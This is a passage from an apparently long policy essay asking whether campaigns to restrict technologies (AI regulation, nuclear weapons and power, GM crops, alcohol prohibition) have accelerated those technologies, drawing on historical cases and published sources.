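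This is a good answer for SB 53. Anthropic pays to comply and its small rivals mostly don't, which is the opposite of what a company trying to price them out would want. Some lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, apply to smaller companies, but only if they train models with an enormous amount of computing power. The answer is weaker for a future law with a lower threshold.

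Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House job. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reported that Amodei then published a defence of Anthropic, saying that it tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Sacks then wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that license drivers), with models waiting in long queues for approval.

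Investors in Anthropic disagree about whether strict rules would concentrate the industry. Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in the company, defended it against Sacks in 2025. Joe Lonsdale, another investor, warned in September 2026 that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His warning is more credible because he could profit from an oligopoly that included Anthropic, but he also invests in start-ups that such rules might hurt.

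Three other big companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024. This counts against the charge, because they should have welcomed the bill if they expected it to drive out enough competitors to make up for what it would cost them, as in the audit example.

Thresholds based on computing power can catch smaller companies over time. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does so if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Belrose assumed, a training run that costs $50 million today will cost $12.5 million in five years. Many more companies could then afford to exceed the threshold, unless the European Commission uses its power to raise it.

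The Act also regulates companies that build "high-risk" products, such as software for choosing job applicants, and fixed costs could matter more for them. In 2021 a team led by the Brussels think tank CEPS estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a start-up with annual revenue of €2 million, the initial cost would be 10–17% of that revenue. The estimate predates the Act's final text and covers companies that apply AI, few of which train the most powerful models.

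Compliance costs on this scale are trivial for companies at the frontier. Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached a pace of $65 billion a year in August 2026. At that rate, it would take in the $44 million that regulation adds to the cost of a GM trait in about six hours. Any company that can afford enough chips to compete with Anthropic can also afford these compliance costs.

The market was already concentrated before most of these laws applied. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models, up from 69% in 2023. Amodei said that AI naturally concentrates economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing.

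Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that governments' failure to regulate search engines, app stores and cloud computing let a few companies dominate the markets that AI now depends on. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, argues that a collapse in investment could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals, as happened with American railroads. If either is right, the industry could consolidate even without a campaign to slow AI.

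An approval queue would hurt small companies more than an audit bill would. A start-up with one product might run out of money during a year's wait that a large company could easily survive, but the large company would have to wait too. Sacks complained that a regulator would hold American companies back, so his version of the argument is about which companies win and doesn't imply that regulation would speed AI up.

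### Would fewer developers go faster?

Large companies can pay for research that small ones can't. The OECD makes this point about the seed industry, and adds that a few big firms may still compete intensely. MacDonald and colleagues found that private spending on crop research rose as the industry consolidated, although they attribute both trends to biotechnology and stronger patents. In AI, fewer companies would also mean less duplication. If two equal developers merged and put all their chips into one training run, they would have twice the computing power either had alone. If computing power for training normally doubles every nine months, that would put them nine months ahead of schedule.

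But compliance costs would not push the leading developers into such a merger, since they can easily afford to comply. The companies at risk are small. Suppose a rule drove out developers who use 5% of the world's AI chips, and the survivors took over all of those chips. The survivors would have about 5% more computing power, which growth at the same rate would add in about 20 days. Even this gain assumes that the companies that closed had contributed nothing to progress.

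New companies often contribute to progress by finding ideas that the leaders missed and by threatening their profits. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a newcomer, because the monopolist's new product partly replaces its existing sales. The OECD describes the same problem in farming, where a company that sells insecticide may hold back a crop that needs none. Google had built chatbots before 2022 but had not opened them to the general public. It hurried to do so after OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT. Without OpenAI in the market, AI development might have been slower.

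Research on other industries doesn't settle which effect is stronger. The OECD found no clear evidence that concentration had reduced innovation in the seed industry. In 2005, Philippe Aghion and co-authors found that innovation among British companies was highest at moderate levels of competition. If that holds for AI, losing a few competitors could speed up development in a crowded market and slow it in one with only three or four serious developers.

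Concentration could also affect speed through politics. A handful of rich companies can lobby together more easily than hundreds of small ones, and they might lobby to remove the rules that slow them down. But they would also be easier for a government to inspect, and would find it easier to agree on a slower pace. The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within hours in September 2026. A binding agreement would probably need a government's help, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

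## Campaigns against nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Privacy law and seed approval restrained companies, but campaigners against nuclear technology also had to deal with governments, which bought every warhead and planned or paid for many of the power stations. The weapons campaigns are the closest precedent for a demand to pause AI, because the United States and the Soviet Union each feared falling behind if it stopped alone. Nuclear power involved much less of this rivalry, and the campaign against it met a different reaction.

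### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. American peace groups had been calling for the United States to stop unilaterally. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told these groups that most Americans would agree with them if both sides had to stop. She had anticipated the objection that Belrose and Leicht make to a one-sided AI pause.

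Voters in western Massachusetts were the first to consider a nuclear weapons freeze, in November 1980, and 59 of 62 towns approved it. In 1982 it was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. It passed in nine of the states, the District and all but three of the cities and counties, by 11.6 million votes to 7.9 million. Polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour, almost the same as in 1982, although President Reagan had spent months attacking the movement.

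The freeze campaign did less well in Congress. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed a non-binding one in May 1983 that left the American and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. Later that month Congress released money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, takes this as evidence that many members liked the idea of a freeze but were not committed to it. The Senate rejected its own version that autumn. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against the Democrat Walter Mondale, whose party had endorsed the freeze.

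The arms buildup that alarmed the campaigners began before their campaign, so it was not a reaction to them. Jon Peterson's *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011) dates its start to President Carter, who backed the MX missile and agreed in 1979 to station new missiles in Europe. In February 1981, more than a year before the freeze resolution reached the Senate, Reagan proposed raising yearly defence spending from $162 billion to $343 billion within five years. David Meyer's history of the movement, *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), starts from changes in nuclear policy that gave dissenters an opening. The 2023 letter on AI also followed a burst of activity.

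The White House mobilised against the nuclear freeze campaign. Its communications director later recalled that officials saw the movement as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence programme. A group from several departments sent speakers around the country. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. Some aides wanted to talk about abortion instead, to divide Catholics who supported the freeze. These efforts were meant to protect existing weapons plans, so even where they worked they did not accelerate the arms race. Missile defence is the only part of the response that might have done so.

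### Where missile defence came from

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began debating the freeze, Reagan announced a research programme to find ways of shooting down Soviet missiles. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars.

Several documents connect Reagan's missile defence programme to the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Maar cites a July 1982 letter in which the physicist Edward Teller recommended missile defence to Reagan as "a uniquely effective reply" to people who wanted a freeze. A writer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, predicted that a missile shield would undercut the movement. Angela Santese's *The SDI* (2023) shows that the anti-freeze group had decided in 1982 that Reagan should convince the public he shared its fear of nuclear war. His speech on missile defence tried to do this by borrowing the language of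 disarmament and promising to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Santese also cites the journalist Frances FitzGerald, who argued that the speech was mainly a response to trouble at home, including the freeze campaign and the fight over the MX missile.

But Reagan had been interested in missile defence long before the freeze movement existed. Teller's laboratory briefed him on it in 1967. In 1979 he visited the command centre that would track incoming missiles, and was shocked to hear that nobody could stop one. The Republican platform of 1980 called for research into missile defence, and a few advisers began meeting about it at the White House in September 1981, when most officials still paid the American freeze movement little attention. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* argues that he had his own strategic vision, which scholars can trace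 in his earlier writings.

The two accounts are compatible, because the freeze can't explain where the idea came from but may well explain the date and wording of the speech, and perhaps how much money followed. The freeze may also have had an indirect effect through the MX. In December 1982 Congress held up money for building the missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history and credited the freeze. Some officials then wanted missile defence as a new bargaining chip with the Soviet Union. However, many members of Congress who had no sympathy for the freeze also disliked the MX, because they doubted that placing the missiles close together would protect them.

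Before the speech, the United States spent roughly $1 billion a year on missile defence research. SDI cost about $30 billion over its first ten years, an increase of about $20 billion. The campaign caused at most that much extra spending, and probably far less, because Reagan had long wanted such a programme.

SDI money paid for research on defences rather than the warheads the campaigners wanted to freeze, and the programme never produced a working shield. It could still have made the arms race worse, since a country that fears a shield has reason to build more missiles to get through it. Reagan's refusal to limit SDI also ended a 1986 summit in Iceland at which he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev were close to agreeing on deep cuts. The following year they signed a treaty eliminating medium-range missiles, so SDI may have delayed some cuts by a few years.

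I would expect the AI equivalent to be more dangerous.

A president who can't talk the public out of its fear of superintelligence could adopt that fear, as Reagan did with the fear of nuclear war, and announce a national programme to build safe AI before anyone builds unsafe AI. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative did not speed up the production of warheads, but a national AI programme would directly speed up AI development.

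### Whether the freeze brought arms talks

Jeffrey Knopf, who took part in the nuclear freeze campaign as a student and later wrote his doctoral thesis on it, found that protest mattered most in deciding whether governments negotiated at all. According to Knopf's *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), the Reagan administration had wanted to modernise its weapons before holding new talks, but pressure from the freeze led it to agree to talks sooner and hurry to prepare its own proposals. Reagan announced his plan for talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, two months after the freeze resolution reached the Senate. *Nuclear Arms Control*, an article published in The New Leader at the time, had warned that the White House might have to negotiate before it was ready. The warning is useful evidence because it was written before the outcome was known.

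Knopf also found that protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began. Early talks did not guarantee a deal, and many observers thought Reagan designed his first offers so that the Soviet Union would refuse them. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that his administration responded to public opposition partly by redefining "strategic stability", the idea that neither side should gain from striking first, to justify policies he already favoured.

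The major nuclear arms treaties came in 1987 and 1991, after the movement had faded. George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that the buildup had produced them, and that his side had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd". In a second article, *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner replies that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American strength had intimidated them, though they would have been reluctant to admit it. Wittner's evidence for the movement's influence is that Gorbachev often met Western campaigners and credited antiwar movements with influencing his thinking. Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit for treaties negotiated after it had lost its influence. Maar lists Meyer among the writers who consider the freeze effective, and the rhetoric scholar J. Michael Hogan among those who don't.

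The historians in this dispute disagree about how much the freeze campaign helped, but none of them claims that it led the United States to build more warheads. Reagan wanted to deploy 100 MX missiles, but in 1985 Congress limited him to 50.

### A test ban that moved tests underground

An earlier campaign, against nuclear tests in the open air, did win a binding rule. In the 1950s these tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and people in many countries protested. President Eisenhower preferred other kinds of arms control, but Knopf found that the protests persuaded his administration to give top priority to ending tests.

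In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear testing from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States then set off 37 explosions in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline, a clear example of speeding up before an expected pause. Both countries stopped in November and did not test again until September 1961, when the Soviet Union broke the moratorium with dozens of explosions in about two months, including the largest in history.

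| Year | US tests | Soviet tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 111 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 69 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 175 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 54 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 | 52 |

(Published counts differ slightly.)

Nobody knows whether the moratorium increased or reduced nuclear testing, because that depends on how many tests there would have been without it. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 355 tests between 1958 and 1962. They would have carried out 240 if testing had stayed at its 1957 rate, but about 760 if it had kept growing as fast as it did between 1955 and 1957, when it doubled.

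The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was more lasting. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections they needed to detect cheating. American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous underground testing programme.

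Testing therefore moved underground. The two superpowers carried out about 570 tests up to the end of 1963 and nearly 1,200 afterwards, before the Soviet Union stopped in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The higher later total doesn't show that the treaty increased testing, because the later period was longer and yearly totals stayed far below the 1962 peak. France and China, which had not signed the treaty, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

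The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout, the danger that had frightened most people. This also removed the main reason for ordinary people to protest, which made a complete test ban harder to win. Unlike the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, it left governments free to keep developing the weapons. An AI law could have a similar effect if it dealt with the harms people notice but did not restrict the training of larger models.

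### Why similar protests had different results

Protesters against nuclear power made much the same arguments in different countries in the 1970s, but some countries kept building reactors and others stopped. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Herbert Kitschelt explained the difference by comparing the political systems of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He looked at how easily outsiders could get a hearing through parties, parliaments or public consultation, and how easily the government could carry out its decisions.

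| | Government could carry out its decisions | Courts, regulators or regions could obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could get a hearing | Sweden | United States |
| Outsiders were mostly shut out | France | West Germany |

In Sweden, parties took up the protesters' cause and the country held a referendum. American opponents used licensing hearings and lawsuits, which delayed reactors and made them more expensive. French and West German protesters had fewer official ways to oppose reactors and turned more often to mass demonstrations and site occupations. France's central government and state-owned power company kept building reactors, and the country now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. West German courts and regional governments could hold up construction, so the result was closer to a stalemate. West German activists, shut out by the established parties, helped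 found the Greens in 1980.

Economics also explains some of these differences. American power companies cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. And four countries are too few to separate the causes. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Felix Kolb studied 18 rich countries up to the 1986 Chernobyl accident. He also found that political institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, disagreement among leaders and whether the movement's goals were achievable.

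Both studies suggest that a protest can fail without provoking the government to do more. France began its large programme of building nuclear plants in 1974, before the biggest demonstrations, to replace imported oil after its price had risen sharply.

### Votes against reactors and what followed

In November 1978, Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a nuclear power station that had already been built at Zwentendorf. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month and put the ban in the constitution in 1999. The plant has never operated, and the ban still stands. Austria instead burned more coal in a new power station a few kilometres away.

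In March 1980, Swedish voters chose among three versions of a nuclear phase-out, and parliament then set 2010 as the end date. The most popular version allowed the country to finish the reactors it was building, so the number in use rose from six to twelve by 1985. Parliament had already planned for thirteen reactors in 1975, so the doubling is not evidence that the campaign caused more to be built.

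The phase-out was slow and partial. The government closed two reactors near Copenhagen in 1999 and 2005. The owners shut four more between 2015 and 2020, mainly because electricity was cheap and reactors were heavily taxed. In 2010 parliament voted by a margin of two votes to let companies replace old reactors, and in 2024 it removed the limit on the number of reactors. Six reactors still run, and the state power company Vattenfall is planning new ones.

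Accidents abroad were decisive in Italy's rejection of nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the last plants closed by 1990. Silvio Berlusconi's government planned to build new ones, but 94% of voters rejected its plans in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Giorgia Meloni's government has since drafted a law to allow modern reactors. In the meantime, Italy has imported a good deal of its electricity, much of it from France and Switzerland, and some of it generated by nuclear plants.

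Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants in 1990 and refused to extend it in 2003. Power companies applied to build new reactors in 2008. After Fukushima the government changed course, and in 2017 voters approved an energy law that banned new plants. On 18 June 2026, parliament voted to lift that ban. It did so as a counter-proposal to a popular initiative against blackouts, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026). Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that left-wing and centrist parties then handed in more than 131,800 signatures to keep the ban. The national vote will be in February 2027.

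Germany has gone furthest. A coalition that included the Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within months, after the Fukushima accident. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off gas supplies. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the phase-out a mistake, but the owners are dismantling the plants.

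| Country | Restriction | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum and ban, 1978 | No reactors; ban in the constitution |
| Sweden | Referendum, 1980; phase-out due by 2010 | Six reactors; new ones planned |
| Italy | Referendums, 1987 and 2011 | No reactors; government wants to allow them |
| Switzerland | Moratorium, 1990–2000; ban on new plants from 2018 | Four reactors; vote on lifting the ban in February 2027 |
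| Germany | Phase-out laws, 2002 and 2011 | No reactors |

The campaigns don't seem to have led to more nuclear power in any of the five cases than there would have been without them. A country that starts building again after a long gap has to make up for the reactors it closed or never built before it comes out ahead. Sweden would need six new reactors to get back to its old total of twelve. The Swiss vote would only let companies apply again for permission to build reactors, as they did in 2008.

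The returns to nuclear power also owe more to new problems than to anger at the old campaigns. Sweden's government wants much more electricity to replace fossil fuels. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas scarce and expensive across Europe, and the Swiss blackout initiative began that summer. There is some countermobilization, and World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026) reports that a group called the Alliance for Secure Electricity Supply has launched a campaign to lift the ban. But supporters of nuclear power had been organising for decades without much success until gas prices rose and cutting emissions became more urgent.

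In the United States, part of the new demand comes from AI. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island, so that its owner could afford to reopen it. The reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

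## Campaigns against genetically modified crops

Opponents of GM crops mostly faced companies, whereas nuclear campaigners faced governments that wanted the technology for themselves. GM opponents fought much the same products in Europe and the United States, with very different results.

Most GM crops are transgenic, meaning they carry a gene from a species they could not breed with. Nearly all the GM crops that farmers grow survive a weedkiller, make a protein that kills insects, or both. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996.

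### Europe's halt on approvals

The first American GM soybeans reached Europe late in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Greenpeace and other groups were campaigning to a public that had little trust in food regulators. From about October 1998, European officials approved no new GM crops.

This halt rested on ministers' declarations, not on a law. In June 1999, according to edie's *EU*, the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would allow no new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Six more countries promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach", according to *Chronology*, a Canadian government history of the dispute.

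The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. American industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. The EU told the WTO's panel that it had no moratorium, but in September 2006 the panel found that it had kept one from June 1999 to August 2003. The panel also found that officials had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in the complaint, and that the countries that banned crops the EU had already approved had not based their bans on proper risk assessments, according to the US trade office's case history, USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

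But the panel did not rule on whether the EU could require approvals, as Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* points out. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, and a month later the two sides agreed to suspend the arbitration.

The halt ended before the ruling. The EU passed its labelling and tracing laws in September 2003, and in May 2004 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet corn made by the Swiss company Syngenta. Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* called this the first new approval since mid-1998. The trade complaint probably added pressure, but the ministers had also got the rules they had asked for. A week after the approval, Times Higher Education (2004) reported that Syngenta had decided not to sell the corn in Europe.

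### What European farmers planted

In 2015 the EU let its members ban the growing of approved GM crops for reasons other than environmental risk. Nineteen countries asked to exclude all or part of their territory. Seed companies could have objected to these requests, but in Germany none did, according to *National prohibitions* by BVL, the federal office that handles them. Little changed in the fields, because none of the five countries then growing GM corn opted out, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015).

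The EU permits cultivation of only one GM crop today, an insect-resistant corn that Spanish farmers first grew commercially in 1998. Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors GM crops, counted 136,338 hectares of it in 2016 and 100,927 in 2021, or 0.7% of the EU's corn. In *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) report, Guerrero (2025) expected almost 70,000 hectares in Spain in 2025, about 95% of the EU total.

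The decline has other causes besides the campaign. Spain has had water shortages, and the crop is worth buying only where the corn borer, a moth, is a problem. But Guerrero also calls the crop obsolete and blames restrictive EU rules for the lack of newer ones. In an earlier text, found in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), the USDA names activists' threats to destroy crops as another deterrent. The department promotes American farm exports, so it has an interest in blaming European rules and activists.

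Some of the restricted work moved abroad. The German chemical company BASF announced in 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stop developing GM crops solely for Europe. European livestock eat large amounts of GM soy imported from the United States, Brazil and Argentina, which made the restrictions easier to keep because farmers who could not grow GM crops could still feed them to their animals. A country that stopped training AI models but let its companies use foreign ones might find the halt similarly easy to keep up, and the halt would have similarly little effect on development abroad.

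### Looser rules for gene editing

Since 2012, a tool called CRISPR has let breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without leaving any foreign gene in it. Laboratories often cannot tell the result from a natural mutation. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, went to court with other groups to have such plants treated as GM, and in July 2018 the EU's highest court agreed with them. The next year national governments asked the European Commission to study the consequences. The Commission concluded that the GM law did not suit these plants, and in 2023 it proposed a new one.

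The European Parliament and national governments adopted the new rules on 17 June 2026. The rules entered into force on 16 July, but gene-edited plants remain under the old law until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

| Kind of plant | Approval after a risk assessment? | Label | Can a country ban its cultivation under GM law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1: edits that could occur naturally or through ordinary breeding | No, only a check that it qualifies | On seed, not food | No |
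| Category 2: more complex edits | Yes, with some flexibility | On seed and food | Yes |
| Transgenic | Yes | On seed and food | Yes |

Opponents see the law as a defeat, and a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) complained that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders". But the law did not loosen the rules for the crops that people campaigned against in the 1990s. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) keeps transgenic plants under the old law because inserted genes might carry specific risks. It also excludes from category 1 any plants edited to survive weedkillers or produce insecticides, the two traits that dominate GM farming. Organic farmers may not use gene-edited plants of either category.

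Britain, now outside the EU, shows the same split. Little (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, reported that Britain had put easier rules for gene-edited crops into effect while 28 older GM products waited for authorisation. Hungary's government wants to keep the country free of GM crops but would be open to non-transgenic methods with strong guarantees, according to *GAIN Reports from December 11, 2025* (2025). These positions look much more like a response to a different technology than a reaction against the old campaign.

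The court case is the best candidate for a backfire, since the farmers' victory prompted the study that led to looser rules. But if they had lost, gene-edited plants would probably have been exempt from the GM law, as plants made with older ways of causing mutations already were. Instead, even plants with the simplest edits will have been under the full law for ten years, from July 2018 to July 2028.

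### From a California ballot to a federal label

Regulators in the United States approved GM crops with few obstacles, so campaigners there mostly asked for labels. Proposition 37, on the California ballot in November 2012, would have required labels on most GM food sold in shops. Earlier polls found that about 90% of Californians supported labelling, according to Food Safety News' *California GMO Labeling Law Named Prop. 37* (2012).

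Supporters raised $9.2 million and opponents, mainly food and seed companies, raised $46 million, according to *2012 California Proposition 37*. That is about $1.50 for each yes vote and $7 for each no vote. Support fell in the weeks before the election, and the measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6%. The advertising very probably contributed to the fall, but the early polls had also asked about labels without mentioning the costs that opponents claimed.

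After California's Proposition 37 failed, the campaign for food labelling moved to smaller states, although a campaign analyst had said in NBC Los Angeles's *Support for Food-Labeling Prop. 37 Dropping, Polls Show* that the idea "may be dead" if the measure failed. Connecticut and Maine soon passed labelling laws that would take effect only if enough nearby states did the same. In February 2014 the Grocery Manufacturers Association and more than two dozen other food and farming groups formed a national coalition to seek a federal law that would override state laws and leave labelling voluntary.

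In May 2014 Vermont passed a law with no such condition, to take effect in July 2016. The industry sued, and a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Vermont has about 0.2% of the US population, but food companies ship the same packages to many states, so they would have to make special packages for Vermont, stop selling there, or label their food everywhere. The coalition, which already existed, now had a deadline of July 2016.

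The House of Representatives passed the bill the industry wanted in July 2015. In March 2016 the Senate blocked a similar bill, which got 48 of the 60 votes it needed to advance. Campbell Soup had already said it would label its GM products nationwide, and General Mills, Mars and Kellogg now said they would too. With a voluntary standard out of reach and Vermont's law about to take effect, the industry accepted a mandatory standard. Vermont's law took effect on 1 July 2016, and on 29 July President Obama signed the federal law that overrode it.

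The federal law was weaker. Companies could print a code for shoppers to scan with a phone instead of a written disclosure. The USDA's rules, which became mandatory in 2022, used the unfamiliar term "bioengineered" and exempted food so refined that tests could no longer detect the altered DNA. That exemption covered much of the sugar and oil made from GM crops.

Campaigners are still fighting over the labeling rules. In October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against both the exemption for refined food and the phone codes. Under the ruling, the Department of Agriculture can still set a minimum amount of GM material that triggers labeling, so some refined food may stay exempt. The law firm Wiley Rein's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (June 2026) reported that the department planned a final rule on refined food by the end of 2026, to take effect in 2028.

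The federal law was a defeat for labeling campaigners compared with Vermont's law, and it bars states from going further. It was still a gain compared with having no campaign, because the food industry had spent years and tens of millions of dollars resisting any mandatory label. Supporters of state AI laws that Congress may override could make the same comparison. The industry's reaction also did not speed up GM farming. More than nine in ten acres of American corn and soybeans were already GM before Vermont's law took effect, and the federal law removed no limit on planting.

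The GM food labels that campaigners won in Vermont may have helped the industry. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from Vermont with surveys from the rest of the country, and estimated that opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont after the labels appeared. Shoppers may have found a plain label reassuring. The fall in opposition was a side effect of the campaign's success, and it happened in one small state over a short period.

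### Did GM farming speed up?

If campaigns had sped up the adoption of GM crops, the effect would probably show in the area planted worldwide. The figures below come from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops, except the 2024 figure, which comes from the market research firm AgbioInvestor.

| Period | What campaigners won | GM area, start to end (million hectares) | Average growth per year | Hectares added per year |
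|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–1998 | Little | 1.7 to 27.8 | About fourfold | 13 million |
| 1998–2004 | Europe's halt | 27.8 to 81 | 19% | 9 million |
| 2004–2010 | Strict EU approval and labelling | 81 to 148 | 11% | 11 million |
| 2010–2016 | EU opt-outs, US labelling laws | 148 to 185 | 4% | 6 million |
| 2016–2024 | Few new limits | 185 to about 210 | 2% | 3 million |

The EU now has under 0.04% of the world's area planted with genetically modified crops. Growth in the worldwide area slowed in every period. But percentage growth slows for any successful product once most of its likely buyers have it, and American farmers had nearly finished switching to modified crops by the 2010s, so the slowdown can't be credited to campaigners either.

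Much of the rise in hectares added after 2004 came from Brazil, where a consumer group's lawsuit had blocked GM soybeans since 1998. Brazilian farmers smuggled seed from Argentina anyway, and the government gave in and legalised the crop in 2003, at first temporarily. Cheaper weed control and China's growing demand for animal feed explain Brazil's adoption of the crop better than any reaction to European protesters, such as companies pushing harder elsewhere because Europe was closed to them.

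Nobody can observe how much land farmers would have planted with GM crops without the campaigns. The total planted area also leaves out crops that never reached the market. In 2004 Monsanto, then the largest developer of GM seed, shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat, partly because North American growers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. Soybeans, corn, cotton and canola still make up about 99% of the GM area.

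Europe's example may have slowed planting in poorer countries too. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the WTO panel that the halt had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict GM trade and research. The US was trying to win a case and may have overstated the effect, but the spread of restrictions it described is the opposite of a backlash.

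### Success or costly delay

In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro judge the campaigns largely successful. They argue that activists changed the course of the technology by finding weak points in the industry. European supermarkets competed for worried shoppers, so once a few chains dropped GM ingredients the others followed, and food manufacturers and farmers lost their customers. American activists found fewer weak points. Schurman and Munro also think that seed companies were slow to understand the opposition because they were confident in their own science.

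In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued that rich Europeans, who had little need of higher yields, exported their rules to African governments whose farmers badly needed those yields. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade's delay to Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A. Their estimate depends on the rice having been ready in 2002. Other researchers reply that, years after that, breeders were still struggling to make it yield as well as ordinary rice.

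Paarlberg, Wesseler and Zilberman all argue that campaigners delayed a useful technology too much. If they are right, the campaigns did serious harm by slowing GM crops, not by speeding them up. High approval costs may also have encouraged the mergers among seed companies, which most campaigners would have hated. But the larger firms still haven't sold European farmers a second GM crop.

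## Alcohol and drug prohibition and its reversals

Drug policy has provoked backlash against both bans and looser laws. Americans turned against their national ban on alcohol in the 1930s, but many also turned against looser marijuana laws in the 1970s and Oregon's looser drug laws in the 2020s. Europeans could easily do without GM corn, whereas millions of people wanted alcohol or drugs and could get them illegally when they were banned.

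### Thirteen years of Prohibition

From January 1920 the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned making, selling and importing alcoholic drinks, which Congress defined to include even weak beer. The country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later, according to the historian Jack Blocker in Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*.

Nobody kept records of illegal drinking, so *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates it from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. Drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. It barely changed when Prohibition ended in December 1933, and took roughly another decade to return to about its pre-Prohibition level.

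Official sales figures, which Ohio State University's *U.S. Consumption of Beverage Alcohol* reproduces, suggest a slower recovery.

| Period | Gallons of pure alcohol per person of drinking age, per year | Compared with 1911–15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1911–15 | 2.56 | 100% |
| 1916–19 | 1.96 | 77% |
| 1934 | 0.97 | 38% |
| 1940 | 1.56 | 61% |
| 1946 | 2.30 | 90% |
| 1960 | 2.07 | 81% |
| 1973 | 2.67 | 104% |

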